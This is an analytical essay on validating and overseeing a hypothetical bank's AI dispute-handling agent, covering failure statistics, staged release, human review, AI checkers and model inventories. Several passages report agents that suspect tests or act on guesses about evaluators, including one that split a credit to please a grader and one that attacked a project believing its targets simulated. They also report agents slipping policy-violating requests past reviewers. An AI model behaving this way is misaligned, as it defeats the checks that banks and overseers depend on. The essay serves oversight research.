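The dispute agent's work most resembles Huyut's cases, which are short and governed by explicit rules, so the low scores further down the table do not predict how it would perform, but the high scores do not either. Rupawalla concludes that banks should not yet let agents run financial workflows unsupervised. That is a fair reading of those 50 tasks, but it may not hold for a narrower job with a refund cap. The invented bank would have to test its agent on its own disputes.

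### How many clean runs are enough?

Two calculations show what such testing can establish. Both assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the probability of another.

Suppose each of the agent's 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time. The share of cases with no error at all is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

About 82% of cases are free of error, so about 360 of the day's 2,000 contain at least one wrong step. Many of those errors will be harmless, such as when the agent searches with the wrong date and then repeats the search correctly. For 99% of cases to be free of error, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

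The second calculation is about whole cases. If the agent fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n test runs is (1 − p)^n. After a perfect test, a validator wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

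The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the validator can say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of cases. To show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000, the validator needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the validator needs about 47,000 runs in total.

The hypothetical bank handles 30,000 disputes in 15 days, so finding enough cases is easier than checking them. At three minutes per case, one clerk would need 1,500 hours to check them all, or about nine months of full-time work. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) reports that developers are already building agents to help with validation, though using them raises further questions.

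Even a proven rate of 1 bad case in 10,000 leaves about 73 among the 730,000 disputes in a year. If each is a mistaken $180 refund, the bank loses about $13,000 and can ignore it, but if each sends a customer's data to a stranger, 73 a year is far too many. Testing is much better suited to common errors. The invented bank's board decided earlier that no more than one refusal in 200 may be wrong, and clerks could support that by checking 600 refusals, one day's supply, and finding no mistakes. (An agent that is wrong only once in 400 refusals meets the board's limit but has just a 22% chance of passing this check, so in practice the bank would examine more refusals and allow a few errors.) The bank cannot run enough tests for rare disasters, so it has to make the harmful action impossible, for example by giving the agent an email tool that can write only to the customer's registered address.

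### Where independence fails

Real errors within a case are not independent. If the agent misreads the hotel's name at the second step, its search for an earlier refund finds nothing and every later step builds on the mistake. When errors cluster like this, they fall on fewer cases, so more than 82% of cases would be free of errors, but the rest would contain more errors each. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that agents notice and correct themselves.

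Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every τ-bench task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them (0.61^8). It did so on 25%, because its success rate was high on some tasks and close to zero on others. This partly helps validators, who can identify the kinds of dispute the agent handles badly and send those to clerks.

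Repeating test cases adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Suppose the bank reaches its 30,000 runs by repeating 300 cases 100 times each, and results from the same case have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 600 independent runs. If the agent never failed, the test would then support a failure rate below 1 in 200, not 1 in 10,000. And if none of the 300 cases included an undated screenshot, the bank would learn nothing about how the agent handles one, however many times it repeated the test.

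A different model may make the same mistake. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to credit a customer for returned payments. The bank's fees had already come out of the credits, but all four models, each from a different company, charged them again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts and usually left the customer $344.20 short. A bank that checked one of these models against another would often have found that they agreed.

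If an agent misreads a rule, it does so in every case of that kind until somebody notices, whereas 40 clerks rarely misread the same rule in the same way on the same day. This is the main weakness in a common defence of agents, that clerks make mistakes too. Clerks do make mistakes, and a bank that holds its agent to a 1-in-10,000 standard has probably never measured its clerks against it.

The 3/n formula applies only to future cases that resemble the tested ones, and fraudsters will deliberately look for cases that don't.

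### Too many paths to list

When the agent received the undated screenshot, it had four options. If it had four at each of its 20 steps, it could follow 4^20 paths, or about 1.1 trillion. At 2,000 disputes a day, the bank would need about 1.5 million years to see each path once. A scorecard with a dozen inputs also has a vast number of possible applicants, but its output normally changes gradually as an input changes, so a validator can test a few points and infer the results between them. With an agent, one sentence in a customer's email can change every step the agent takes afterward.

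Nagaraj and Lee argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* that analysts generally cannot list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. Banks already have a technique that helps with this, reverse stress testing, which starts from a disaster and works back to what could cause it. For the dispute agent, the disaster might be 600 honest customers wrongly refused in a day. One possible cause, which validators can simulate in an afternoon, is a database that times out and returns an empty record that the agent treats as a lack of evidence.

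Another approach is to test types of situation instead of individual paths. The draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends a balanced set of scenarios that includes routine and difficult tasks, requests outside the agent's job, tool failures, outdated data and hidden instructions in outside documents. Hsu was Acting Comptroller of the OCC before the agencies excluded agents from their guidance. The draft also calls for minimum results, or floors, to be set before testing starts. Failing a safety floor would block approval whatever the agent's average, so good results on routine disputes could not hide a rare but serious failure.

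Most of these scenarios require simulation, with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. Simulated people can be too agreeable. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent put $10,105.91 into a company's operating account without asking how much the owner wanted there, and the simulated bank manager told it to leave the money there. The owner had wanted $6,000 in the account and the rest put toward a credit line. Real staff might also have let the mistake through, but a validator cannot learn from a simulation whether they would have.

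Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute investigated a model's attack on a real software project during a security evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Rupawalla reports a milder case in banking. An agent considered paying a customer one credit of $204, but guessed that the evaluator wanted to see two deposits and paid $121 and $83 instead. The customer lost nothing, but the agent acted on its guess about the evaluator instead of the bank's instructions. Hsu and colleagues recommend that every result state how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its tools, data and permissions. That is sensible, but it would not show what the agent assumed about the test.

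### Ongoing monitoring

A scorecard doesn't change after validation, so staff compare defaults with predictions and watch for outside changes, such as a recession or a new type of customer. The dispute agent can change when the bank edits its instructions or the vendor updates the model, and either can void the validation. The agent also changes the conditions it works in, because its email to the customer affects what evidence comes back, and customers learn from its past decisions which claims succeed.

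Little research focuses on whether an agent's validation stays valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, puts only 14 mainly in that category, compared with 105 on how agents behave in tests.

A bank can borrow one measure from that testing work, in which Rabanser and colleagues compare the types of action an agent takes, and their order, between runs on the same task. The invented bank could make the same comparison between weeks. If the agent searched for an earlier refund in 92% of hotel disputes when the validators approved it and does so in 70% now, something has changed, even if the refusal rate hasn't. The bank would see this within days, without a clerk having to decide which refunds were right.

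Checking the decisions themselves takes longer. Suppose clerks re-examine 100 refusals a day, and the share of wrong ones doubles from the board's limit of 0.5% to 1%. The clerks then find about one mistake a day instead of one every two days, a difference that chance can easily produce for a week or two. After 20 days they have found about 20 mistakes instead of the expected 10, which is unlikely to be chance. By then the agent has wrongly refused about 120 honest customers across all its refusals.

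For this reason, validators also need a list of events that trigger a new review even if the performance metrics haven't changed. Informa Connect's article suggests several, such as a changed instruction, a kind of input that the test cases never covered, a near miss, and a change to the model that does the grading. It also treats a stable average with more extreme results as a deterioration. The list is sound, but the bank may miss some of these events unless it looks for them, since a vendor can change a model without announcing it.

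### Staged release

If tests before launch leave this much uncertain, the bank can start the agent with little power and give it more as evidence accumulates. SR 26-2 already describes something similar for conventional models that a bank needs urgently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that efforts to control advanced AI should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live data. One reason it gives is that Anthropic found signs, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, that the model had considered whether it was being tested.

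The dispute agent could begin in shadow mode, in which it works on real disputes and proposes decisions while clerks settle the cases as before. Validators could then collect evidence from real cases at no risk. But the agent's emails aren't sent, so nobody learns how the customer would have replied. Lenders have a similar problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Shadow mode can therefore test the agent's first few steps well, but its later ones only poorly.

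Next, the bank could give the agent full control of a small share of disputes, chosen at random so that they resemble the rest. With 100 cases a day, the agent could pay out at most $50,000 daily instead of $1 million, and clerks could check all 100 in five hours. After a month with no serious failure in 3,000 cases, the bank could claim a serious failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days at that pace. At 36 changes a year, the bank would have altered the agent's instructions, policy, tools or foundation model about 30 times by then.

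## Who can challenge an agent that acts on its own?

A staged release depends on people who notice the agent's mistakes and get the agent changed. This is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve called a guiding principle of SR 11-7 in the letter introducing the guidance.

### What effective challenge assumes

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Reviewers should gain nothing if the model passes, know enough to find its faults, and have enough influence in the bank to get them fixed. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies instead list expertise, independence and organisational standing.

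Expertise and standing are close to the old criteria of competence and influence, but independence does not cover everything that incentives did. A clerk who approves an agent's decisions is independent if they did not build the agent, and they may also report to a different manager from the people who did. But if the bank expects the clerk to handle 150 cases a shift, every objection takes time, and the clerk has a good reason to click "approve".

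Both versions also assume that reviewers have time. Suppose a validator finds in March that a scorecard underestimates defaults among students. A committee limits the scorecard's use in April, and the developers deliver a revised one in June. The bank makes some bad loans in the meantime, but loan officers can override the score, and the scorecard stays the same while the bank debates the validator's criticism.

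The dispute agent can pay a claim seconds after it reads the evidence, and it settles about 60,000 disputes between monthly committee meetings. So each of the three qualities requires something different.

Challenging a model used to take expertise in statistics. SR 26-2 describes understanding a vendor model's design and development data as sound practice, but it also says the vendor may withhold them. Nobody at the invented bank can examine the foundation model that way, so the useful experts are the people who know what the agent should have done. A lawyer can say whether a refusal letter meets Regulation Z, a fraud investigator knows what a faked hotel email looks like, and a security engineer can try to take over the agent through a customer's message, but few validation teams employ all three.

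Validators' independence is getting harder to keep. Banks' model risk managers want to be involved while AI systems are still in development, and they expect the first line (the business units and their developers) to take charge of testing, according to the coverage that Risk.net collects under *Model validation*. Early involvement makes sense if a review after launch comes too late, but a validator who helps choose an agent's tools will later be reviewing their own advice. The bank could have one validator advise the developers and another, who took no part, decide whether the agent goes live.

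A validator's standing, or power to get faults fixed, changes most with agents. A validator who finds a fault in a scorecard can send it back to the bank's own developers, but a vendor will not retrain a foundation model because one customer's validator objects. The validator can instead get the bank to lower the agent's refund cap, rewrite an instruction, remove a tool or shut the agent down. Someone on the night shift also needs authority to stop the agent without first asking the manager whose budget depends on it.

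### In the loop or on the loop

Banks usually deal with the problem of speed by adding a person, either "in the loop" to approve each action or "on the loop" to monitor the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall results.

A human in the loop restores the pause that effective challenge relied on. Reviewing all 2,000 of the dispute agent's daily cases at three minutes each takes 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time clerks. That may still be cheaper than having clerks settle the disputes themselves, so the claim in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that approving each action of such an agent is "impossible by construction" is too strong here. A clerk needs to approve only the refund and the letter, because most of the agent's 40,000 daily steps only fetch information.

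With a person on the loop, the bank might have clerks check a random 5% of finished cases. That is 100 cases and five hours a day. If 1 case in 1,000 is bad, the agent produces two bad cases a day, and the sample catches

2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a day,

or one every ten days on average, after about 20 have gone through. The wait is often longer. The chance that none of those 20 cases lands in the sample is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

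Reviewing a sample of finished cases also arguably falls short of what the OCC means by "on the loop," because nobody can intervene once a letter has gone out. The bank can easily fix this by holding every letter for a day, since Regulation Z gives a card issuer weeks to resolve a dispute. A clerk who found a bad letter could then withdraw it and look for others like it in the same queue.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's factors for choosing the level of human involvement include the consequences of an action, whether it is reversible, and the operating volume. Volume is an awkward factor because more cases make individual approval less practical but also multiply the damage from a repeated mistake.

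Regulators have largely stopped expecting a person to approve everything an agent does. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions. Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, described it as a potential shift at the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, which it consults on the technology, had already discussed in February how strained the idea of a human in the loop was becoming (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

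The Financial Stability Board's position is a compromise. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published on 10 June, offers banks twelve non-binding practices, including human oversight that fits a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. By October the board was calling for more human oversight of agents, with clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

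Triggers suit the dispute agent. The bank could send a clerk every proposed refusal, every second payment on the same dispute and every claim that rests on undated evidence. If that came to 700 cases a day, clerks would need 35 hours instead of 100, and they would see the hotel claim before the bank paid it. Code outside the language model should apply the triggers, because an agent that decides when to ask a clerk can also misjudge when to ask.

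### How well do people catch an AI's mistakes?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a clerk who looks at a bad case recognises it. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. They call the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing flying tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present.

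*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test. In it, 80 volunteers approved or denied requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later fills a harmlessly named file with the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor.

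| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the request as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

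With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the requests they should have stopped. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. It is uncertain whether the fourth display worked better than the third, because the plausible range for the difference included zero after statistical adjustment. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people using either display approved 7 of 30.

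The dispute agent that splits a $700 refund into two $350 payments would exploit the same weakness, because a clerk who sees only "refund $350" has no reason to object to the second payment.

With these error rates, clerks in the sampling example take longer to catch a bad case. If they miss 24% of the bad cases they read, they catch one every 13 days in the 5% sample instead of every ten. If they miss 55%, they catch one every 22 days, and about 44 bad cases go through in that time.

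Full approval would also block sound decisions, because reviewers turned down about 14% of legitimate requests even with the best display. At that rate, clerks who reviewed all 2,000 disputes would block about 280 sound decisions a day to stop one or two bad ones. Over time they would learn that the agent is nearly always right and start approving more, which would block fewer sound decisions but let more bad ones through. Hossain and colleagues could not observe this because half of their requests were bad, and people who expect trouble look harder for it. Their reviewers were also volunteers recruited on social media with about 20 minutes' experience of the task, so trained clerks might do better.

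Better displays can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. In the last study, a new display helped people find errors faster but not noticeably more often, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A refusal letter with neatly listed steps could reassure a clerk in the same way.

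Experts working alongside agents miss things too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinates' errors, though the agents also corrected one another. In one important catch, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong crystal structure, and the agents then found the bias that had caused it.

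*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check debt cases in which the borrower never answered the lawsuit. It raised reviewers' accuracy by 6%, cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by more than 25%, and reduced errors in checking one of the balances by 62%. The assistant supplied citations, and the reviewer judged one requirement at a time. The bank's clerks have a harder job if they receive only a finished decision to accept or reject. Narrower questions would probably help them, such as whether the evidence has a date and whether the hotel has already refunded the customer.

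The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. If a bank's clerks can approve an agent's refusal with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, they have an incentive to agree with the agent.

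A bank can measure whether people are really checking an agent's proposals. Hsu and colleagues note that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the bank has recorded in its policy. They suggest tracking how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also recommend planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking those actions so they do no harm. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a bank planted 20 bad refunds in a week and clerks stopped 15, their catch rate would be 75%, though with so few test cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

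For agents that people only monitor, Hsu and colleagues would test the handover to a person, including how long the person takes to acknowledge an alert and gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A ten-minute delay would affect about 14 of the dispute agent's cases if it works around the clock. A trading agent could do far more damage in that time.

### Can AI supply the challenge?

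An AI checker can read every case in seconds and does not get tired. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the board's June consultation pointed banks towards such checkers because continuous human monitoring cannot keep up. Banks could use a checker to review the dispute agent's decisions as they happen, or to help validators examine ordinary models such as credit scorecards.

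In *Bot's job?*, a Risk.net article from around 2022, some quants, who build and test banks' models, doubted that bots could validate those models, while supervisors cautiously welcomed the idea. The main objection today is that an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) makes this argument about the review of scientific papers. Human reviewers have different biases, which partly cancel out, whereas AI models trained on similar data are likely to make the same errors as each other.

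The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two AI checkers each miss a share *m* of bad refusal letters, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The chance that both miss the same bad letter is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 30% of bad letters and their misses are unrelated, 9% of bad letters get past both. That rises to 19.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If they always miss the same letters, 30% get past both and the second checker adds nothing.

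*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) offers some evidence on how far real systems share blind spots. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so their blind spots overlapped only in part. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This matters for the bank because the dispute agent's worst mistakes may also be omissions, such as never checking how often a customer contests charges. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well.

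Supervisors and banks accept the objection and treat it as a design problem. The OCC (2026) writes in its framework that higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation". Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that answered the FSB's consultation, argues that effective challenge disappears if the checking system shares models or data with the system it checks. Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, compares using the same AI tools everywhere to having one analyst do both the first line's work and the second line's checks on it (*Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article on Risk.net).

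In the same article, Carlos Diaz of the consultancy McKinsey says that agents will free validators' time without replacing them, and that many banks report 20% to 30% faster validation. Those gains came from traditional automation, such as scripts that gather data and fill in a draft report, so a bank that bought agents because of that figure would be crediting them with work that scripts already do. McKinsey advises banks on these projects.

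### What does the agent add?

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, a November 2026 paper by M. Ahmadi Achachlouei, proposes comparing three ways of validating a model. P0 is current practice. In P1, code runs a fixed set of tests on stored evidence without a language model, nobody can skip a step, and people make the approvals. P2 adds a single agent task to P1, such as reviewing the developers' submission. The difference between P0 and P1 is the gain from ordinary automation, and only the difference between P1 and P2 is credited to the agent. The agent may never waive a test or approve a model.

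Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit scorecard containing five planted faults. P1's tests expose three of the faults. One is a wrong weight that raises an applicant's score from 536 to 561, above the cut-off of 550, so a refusal becomes an approval. Someone has to read the evidence to find the other two. For example, the developers wrote in their note that the predictions were acceptable, although 45 borrowers in one group defaulted when only 20 were expected to.

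Achachlouei then scored five simple scripts that stand in for agents. One is an ideal reviewer. The other four are flawed. One only repeats what P1 has reported, one escalates every case, one reports harmless differences as defects, and one believes whatever the developers wrote. On ordinary measures, these four tie, with 4 of 6 cases right and 3 of 5 faults found, but P1 had already found all three. Measuring them against P1 shows that they find neither of the two remaining faults. It also reveals their separate failings, such as the 12 unnecessary requests from the script that escalates everything.

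The baseline score also changes when P1 does. After the first round, Achachlouei added a calibration check for each group of borrowers to P1, which exposed a fourth fault. The script that only repeats P1 then scored 5 of 6 and 4 of 5, though the script itself had not changed. A bank that looked only at such scores would conclude that its agent was improving.

An agent that finds new faults must still pay for itself. The hours it has to save on each validation are

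h = (C/N + c) / r,

where C is the fixed cost, N the number of validations, c the extra cost of each one and r the hourly cost of staff. With a fixed cost of $100,000, an extra $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save about 67 hours on each of 10 validations, or 14 hours on each of 50. The hours that validators spend checking the agent's work count against it.

Achachlouei has not yet tested an AI agent. The five scripts, which were written for this purpose, show that the scoring can tell good reviewers from bad ones. The scoring took several attempts, and an earlier version passed all 41 of its own checks despite five defects that made its results misleading. The planned pilot would use 24 agent outputs, which can show whether the method is workable but not whether an agent is safe or worth its cost. It is therefore still unclear whether AI can provide effective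 challenge to a bank's models.

The method also applies to a checker for the dispute agent. Code can already catch a second payment on one dispute or a missed search, so the bank should count only the other bad cases that a language-model checker catches. Suppose a checker from a different vendor catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 2% of sound cases. With two such bad cases a day, it would send clerks about 41 cases daily, of which 1.4 on average would be bad. Reviewing them would take roughly two hours. Even if clerks missed a quarter of the bad cases they were sent, they would stop about one a day, compared with one every ten days from five hours of random sampling a day.

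The bank would still need to check a random sample of the unflagged cases, because they include the bad cases the checker missed. If 0.6 bad cases a day remained among nearly 1,960 unflagged ones, clerks who read 100 of them daily would find a bad case about once a month.

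## What should an inventory record about agents and the vendor models beneath them?

Suppose a clerk finds that the dispute agent treats an empty reply from the transaction database as proof that a customer has had no earlier refund. The fault may lie in the agent's instructions, in the search tool or in the foundation model. If it lies in the tool or the model, other agents that use the same part may have the same fault, and the bank has to find out which ones they are. Banks keep a model inventory partly to answer questions like this.

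### What the list is for

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say it is common industry practice to keep comprehensive information on models in use or under development. They say the level of detail can vary, but an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. They do not specify which facts to record.

SR 11-7 was more specific about what to record for each model: its purpose, any restrictions on its use, the sources of its inputs, the components beneath it (which might include other models), the date of its last update, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. Those headings are a reasonable starting point for a bank that wants to list its agents, even though the agencies have withdrawn the guidance.

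Validators use the inventory to see which reviews are due, and auditors use it to check that the reviews took place. Entries for ordinary models change slowly, and one written for a credit scorecard in January is usually still right in June. Because footnote 3 excludes agents, an American bank can leave them off the list. The invented bank would then list the fraud model that its dispute agent consults but not the agent itself, which can ignore the fraud model's score.

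### One entry or many?

A bank that lists its agents first has to decide what gets its own entry. Suppose a bank runs ten agents on one vendor's foundation model, and its dispute agent handles both credit and debit cards. The bank could make one entry for the foundation model, ten for the agents, or one for each use, which would give the dispute agent two.

A single entry for the foundation model takes the least work and suits facts that are the same for every agent, such as the vendor's name and the contract. But it cannot show that one agent pays refunds while another drafts memos. An entry for each agent is the most natural choice, because the agent is what validators test and staff switch off.

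Counting uses, as Singapore's proposed guidelines do when they have firms rate each use of AI, picks up new uses of an existing agent that the other two methods miss. A manager could point the dispute agent at complaints about cash machines without changing its instructions. The agent would be the same, but the customers, the evidence and some of the legal deadlines would differ. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest further analysis of the new use and a review of the existing controls, but nobody will do that analysis if the new use isn't recorded.

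SR 11-7 called for a separate inventory entry, cross-referenced to the others, for any variation of a model that warranted its own validation. Under that rule, the dispute agent gets separate entries for credit and debit cards, because Regulation E sets shorter deadlines for debit cards and validators have to test whether the agent meets them. Applying the rule to every change of instructions, policy, tools or foundation model would add 36 entries a year for the agent, so a version history inside one entry is more sensible.

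The best arrangement is probably three linked lists, one each for foundation models, agents and uses. If ten agents ran on one foundation model and had 14 uses between them, the bank would keep 25 records. When the vendor announced that it would retire a version, staff could find all ten agents from the model's record. If the bank kept only the list of uses, it would have to record the version 14 times, and staff could miss an entry when updating them.

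Some agents complicate the count by starting other agents to share the work. If the dispute agent started three helpers for each case to gather evidence, the bank would have 6,000 new agents a day, most of which would last about a minute. Listing each helper in the inventory would be pointless, but the bank can record in the dispute agent's entry whether it may start helpers, how many at once and with what permissions, and keep the details of individual helpers in logs.

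### The dispute agent's entry

The table shows what an entry might hold, using invented values. The last column gives one way each value could become wrong even if nobody changed the entry.

| Field | Entry | How it could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | credit card and debit card disputes | a manager sends it complaints about cash machines |
| Owner | head of card operations | the owner moves to another job |
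| Foundation model | vendor, model name and dated version | the software requests the vendor's newest version instead of the dated one |
| Instructions | version 14, with the approver's name | a developer softens a sentence to reduce complaints |
| Documents it reads | refund policy, version 9 | the card department revises the policy for its clerks |
| Tools | transaction search, policy search, email, refund | the database team changes what an empty reply means |
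| Permissions | read card accounts; pay the cardholder only | the agent shares a login with another program, which receives a new right |
| Memory | none between cases | a developer switches on notes to save time |
| Spending limit | $500 per dispute without approval | an upgrade applies the limit to each payment instead |
| Other models and agents it can call | fraud model; translation agent | the owner of the translation agent changes its foundation model |
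| Shutdown | who can stop it, how, and who takes over open cases | the clerks who would take over move to other work |
| Validation | date, result and the exact versions tested | any of the changes above |

The entry should state exactly what the spending limit covers, because an agent limited to $500 per payment can still send $350 twice. The bank should copy permissions from the payment system, because a design document records only what the developers meant to allow. The bank should also record the date staff last tried the shutdown procedure and what happens to a customer whom the agent has promised a refund but not yet paid.

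An agent's memory needs the most explanation in its inventory entry. If the agent keeps notes from earlier cases, its behaviour can shift a little every day without anyone editing it. It might note that a certain hotel always accepts cancellations, and then pay every claim against that hotel. A version number cannot capture these changes, so the entry would have to record who reads the notes, how long the agent keeps them and how staff can delete a bad one.

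The memo-drafting tool could have a much shorter entry, since it has no payment tool, spending limit or customers, but the entry would still need a link to the foundation model.

### Changes that nobody registers

A bank's change process usually starts when a developer asks to alter a model, but several rows in the table belong to people who don't think of themselves as changing a model. Suppose the card department adds a sentence to the refund policy telling clerks to use discretion with long-standing customers. Clerks understand roughly what that means, but the agent reads the sentence the next morning and starts to accept weak evidence from anyone who mentions having banked there for years. Nobody edited the agent directly, and the department had no reason to suspect that a policy document was part of it.

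Software can catch most changes of this type. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if even a comma does. Before each case, the program around the agent can calculate codes for the instructions, tool list, permissions and policy documents and compare them with the codes in the inventory. If they differ, it sends the case to a clerk. The agent then cannot run on an unregistered configuration, so the entry stays accurate without relying on anyone's memory.

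The drawback is that even correcting a spelling mistake would stop the agent until someone approved the new version. The bank would need a faster approval process for trivial edits, and people under pressure will be tempted to label larger edits trivial. The volume is manageable with ten agents. If all ten changed as often as the dispute agent, the bank would register 360 changes a year, or between one and two each working day. With 100 agents it would register about 14 a day, too many to expect staff to process by hand.

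The entry should also record what each validation result depends on. Tests of the refund cap, or of the rule that limits emails to the customer's registered address, check ordinary code and stay valid when the language model changes, but tests of how the agent judges an undated screenshot do not. At 36 changes a year, the agent changes about every ten days on average, so a bare note that it passed validation in March is weak evidence about the agent running in June. A bank that has recorded the dependencies needs to repeat only the tests that a change has undermined.

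### What the bank rents

The codes cannot cover the foundation model, because it runs on the vendor's computers and the bank never sees its parameters, also called weights.

SR 26-2's section on vendor products covers data and parameter values as well as complete models. The agencies hold that the principles still apply when a vendor withholds its code, data or methods. Validating the product remains important, and the bank's own staff or an outside party can do it. The bank should keep monitoring whether the product is accurate and fit for its purpose. If the bank customises it, sound practice is to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

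The advice on customisation fits the dispute agent well, because the bank wrote or chose everything it added to the vendor's model. Footnote 3 excludes the agent from the section, but a bank can still follow the advice.

Keeping the vendor's model from changing is harder. Vendors commonly offer a dated version, which they promise not to alter, and a general name that always points to their latest release. A developer who uses the general name gets improvements automatically, but an update can make the agent's validation out of date overnight. The inventory should record which one the software requests, and the bank should probably forbid the general name for any agent that can pay money or write to customers.

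Vendors retire old models, so a bank cannot keep using a dated version indefinitely. In 2025, Anthropic's stated policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Suppose the dispute agent's vendor does the same, and the bank moves 100 disputes a day to the new version while clerks check every one. After 60 days and 6,000 cases without a serious failure, the bank could claim a serious failure rate below about 1 in 2,000. To reach 1 in 10,000 before the deadline, it would have to send the new version 500 cases a day and pay clerks for 25 hours of checking a day. The bank could afford that for one agent, but all ten would have the same deadline.

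SR 11-7 told banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable or the vendor stopped supporting it. SR 26-2 has no equivalent sentence, even though vendors now routinely retire models.

Once the vendor retires a version, the bank can no longer run it. A customer might complain in November about a refusal from March, and if the version had been retired by then, a validator could not replay the case on the model that decided it. Regulation Z requires card issuers to keep evidence of compliance for two years, which may be longer than the vendor keeps the version available. The bank therefore has to store the agent's whole trajectory when the decision is made, including the documents the agent read.

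The model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models. In the worst hour, one fault affected about 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic had not changed the model itself, so an inventory would have shown no change.

Repeated testing is the bank's only real defence here. Each night, the dispute agent could work through the same 200 old disputes on a simulated payment system. Suppose it normally refuses 60 of them, or 30%. Chance alone would move that figure by about six or seven on a typical night. If an unannounced change pushed refusals up to 45%, the agent would refuse about 90, and staff would know by morning. If the change pushed them up to only 33%, one night's 66 would look perfectly ordinary, and the increase would take around ten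 nights to stand out. In ten days the agent would have refused about 600 extra customers. (The delay is probably shorter in practice, because many of the fixed cases would come out the same way every night.)

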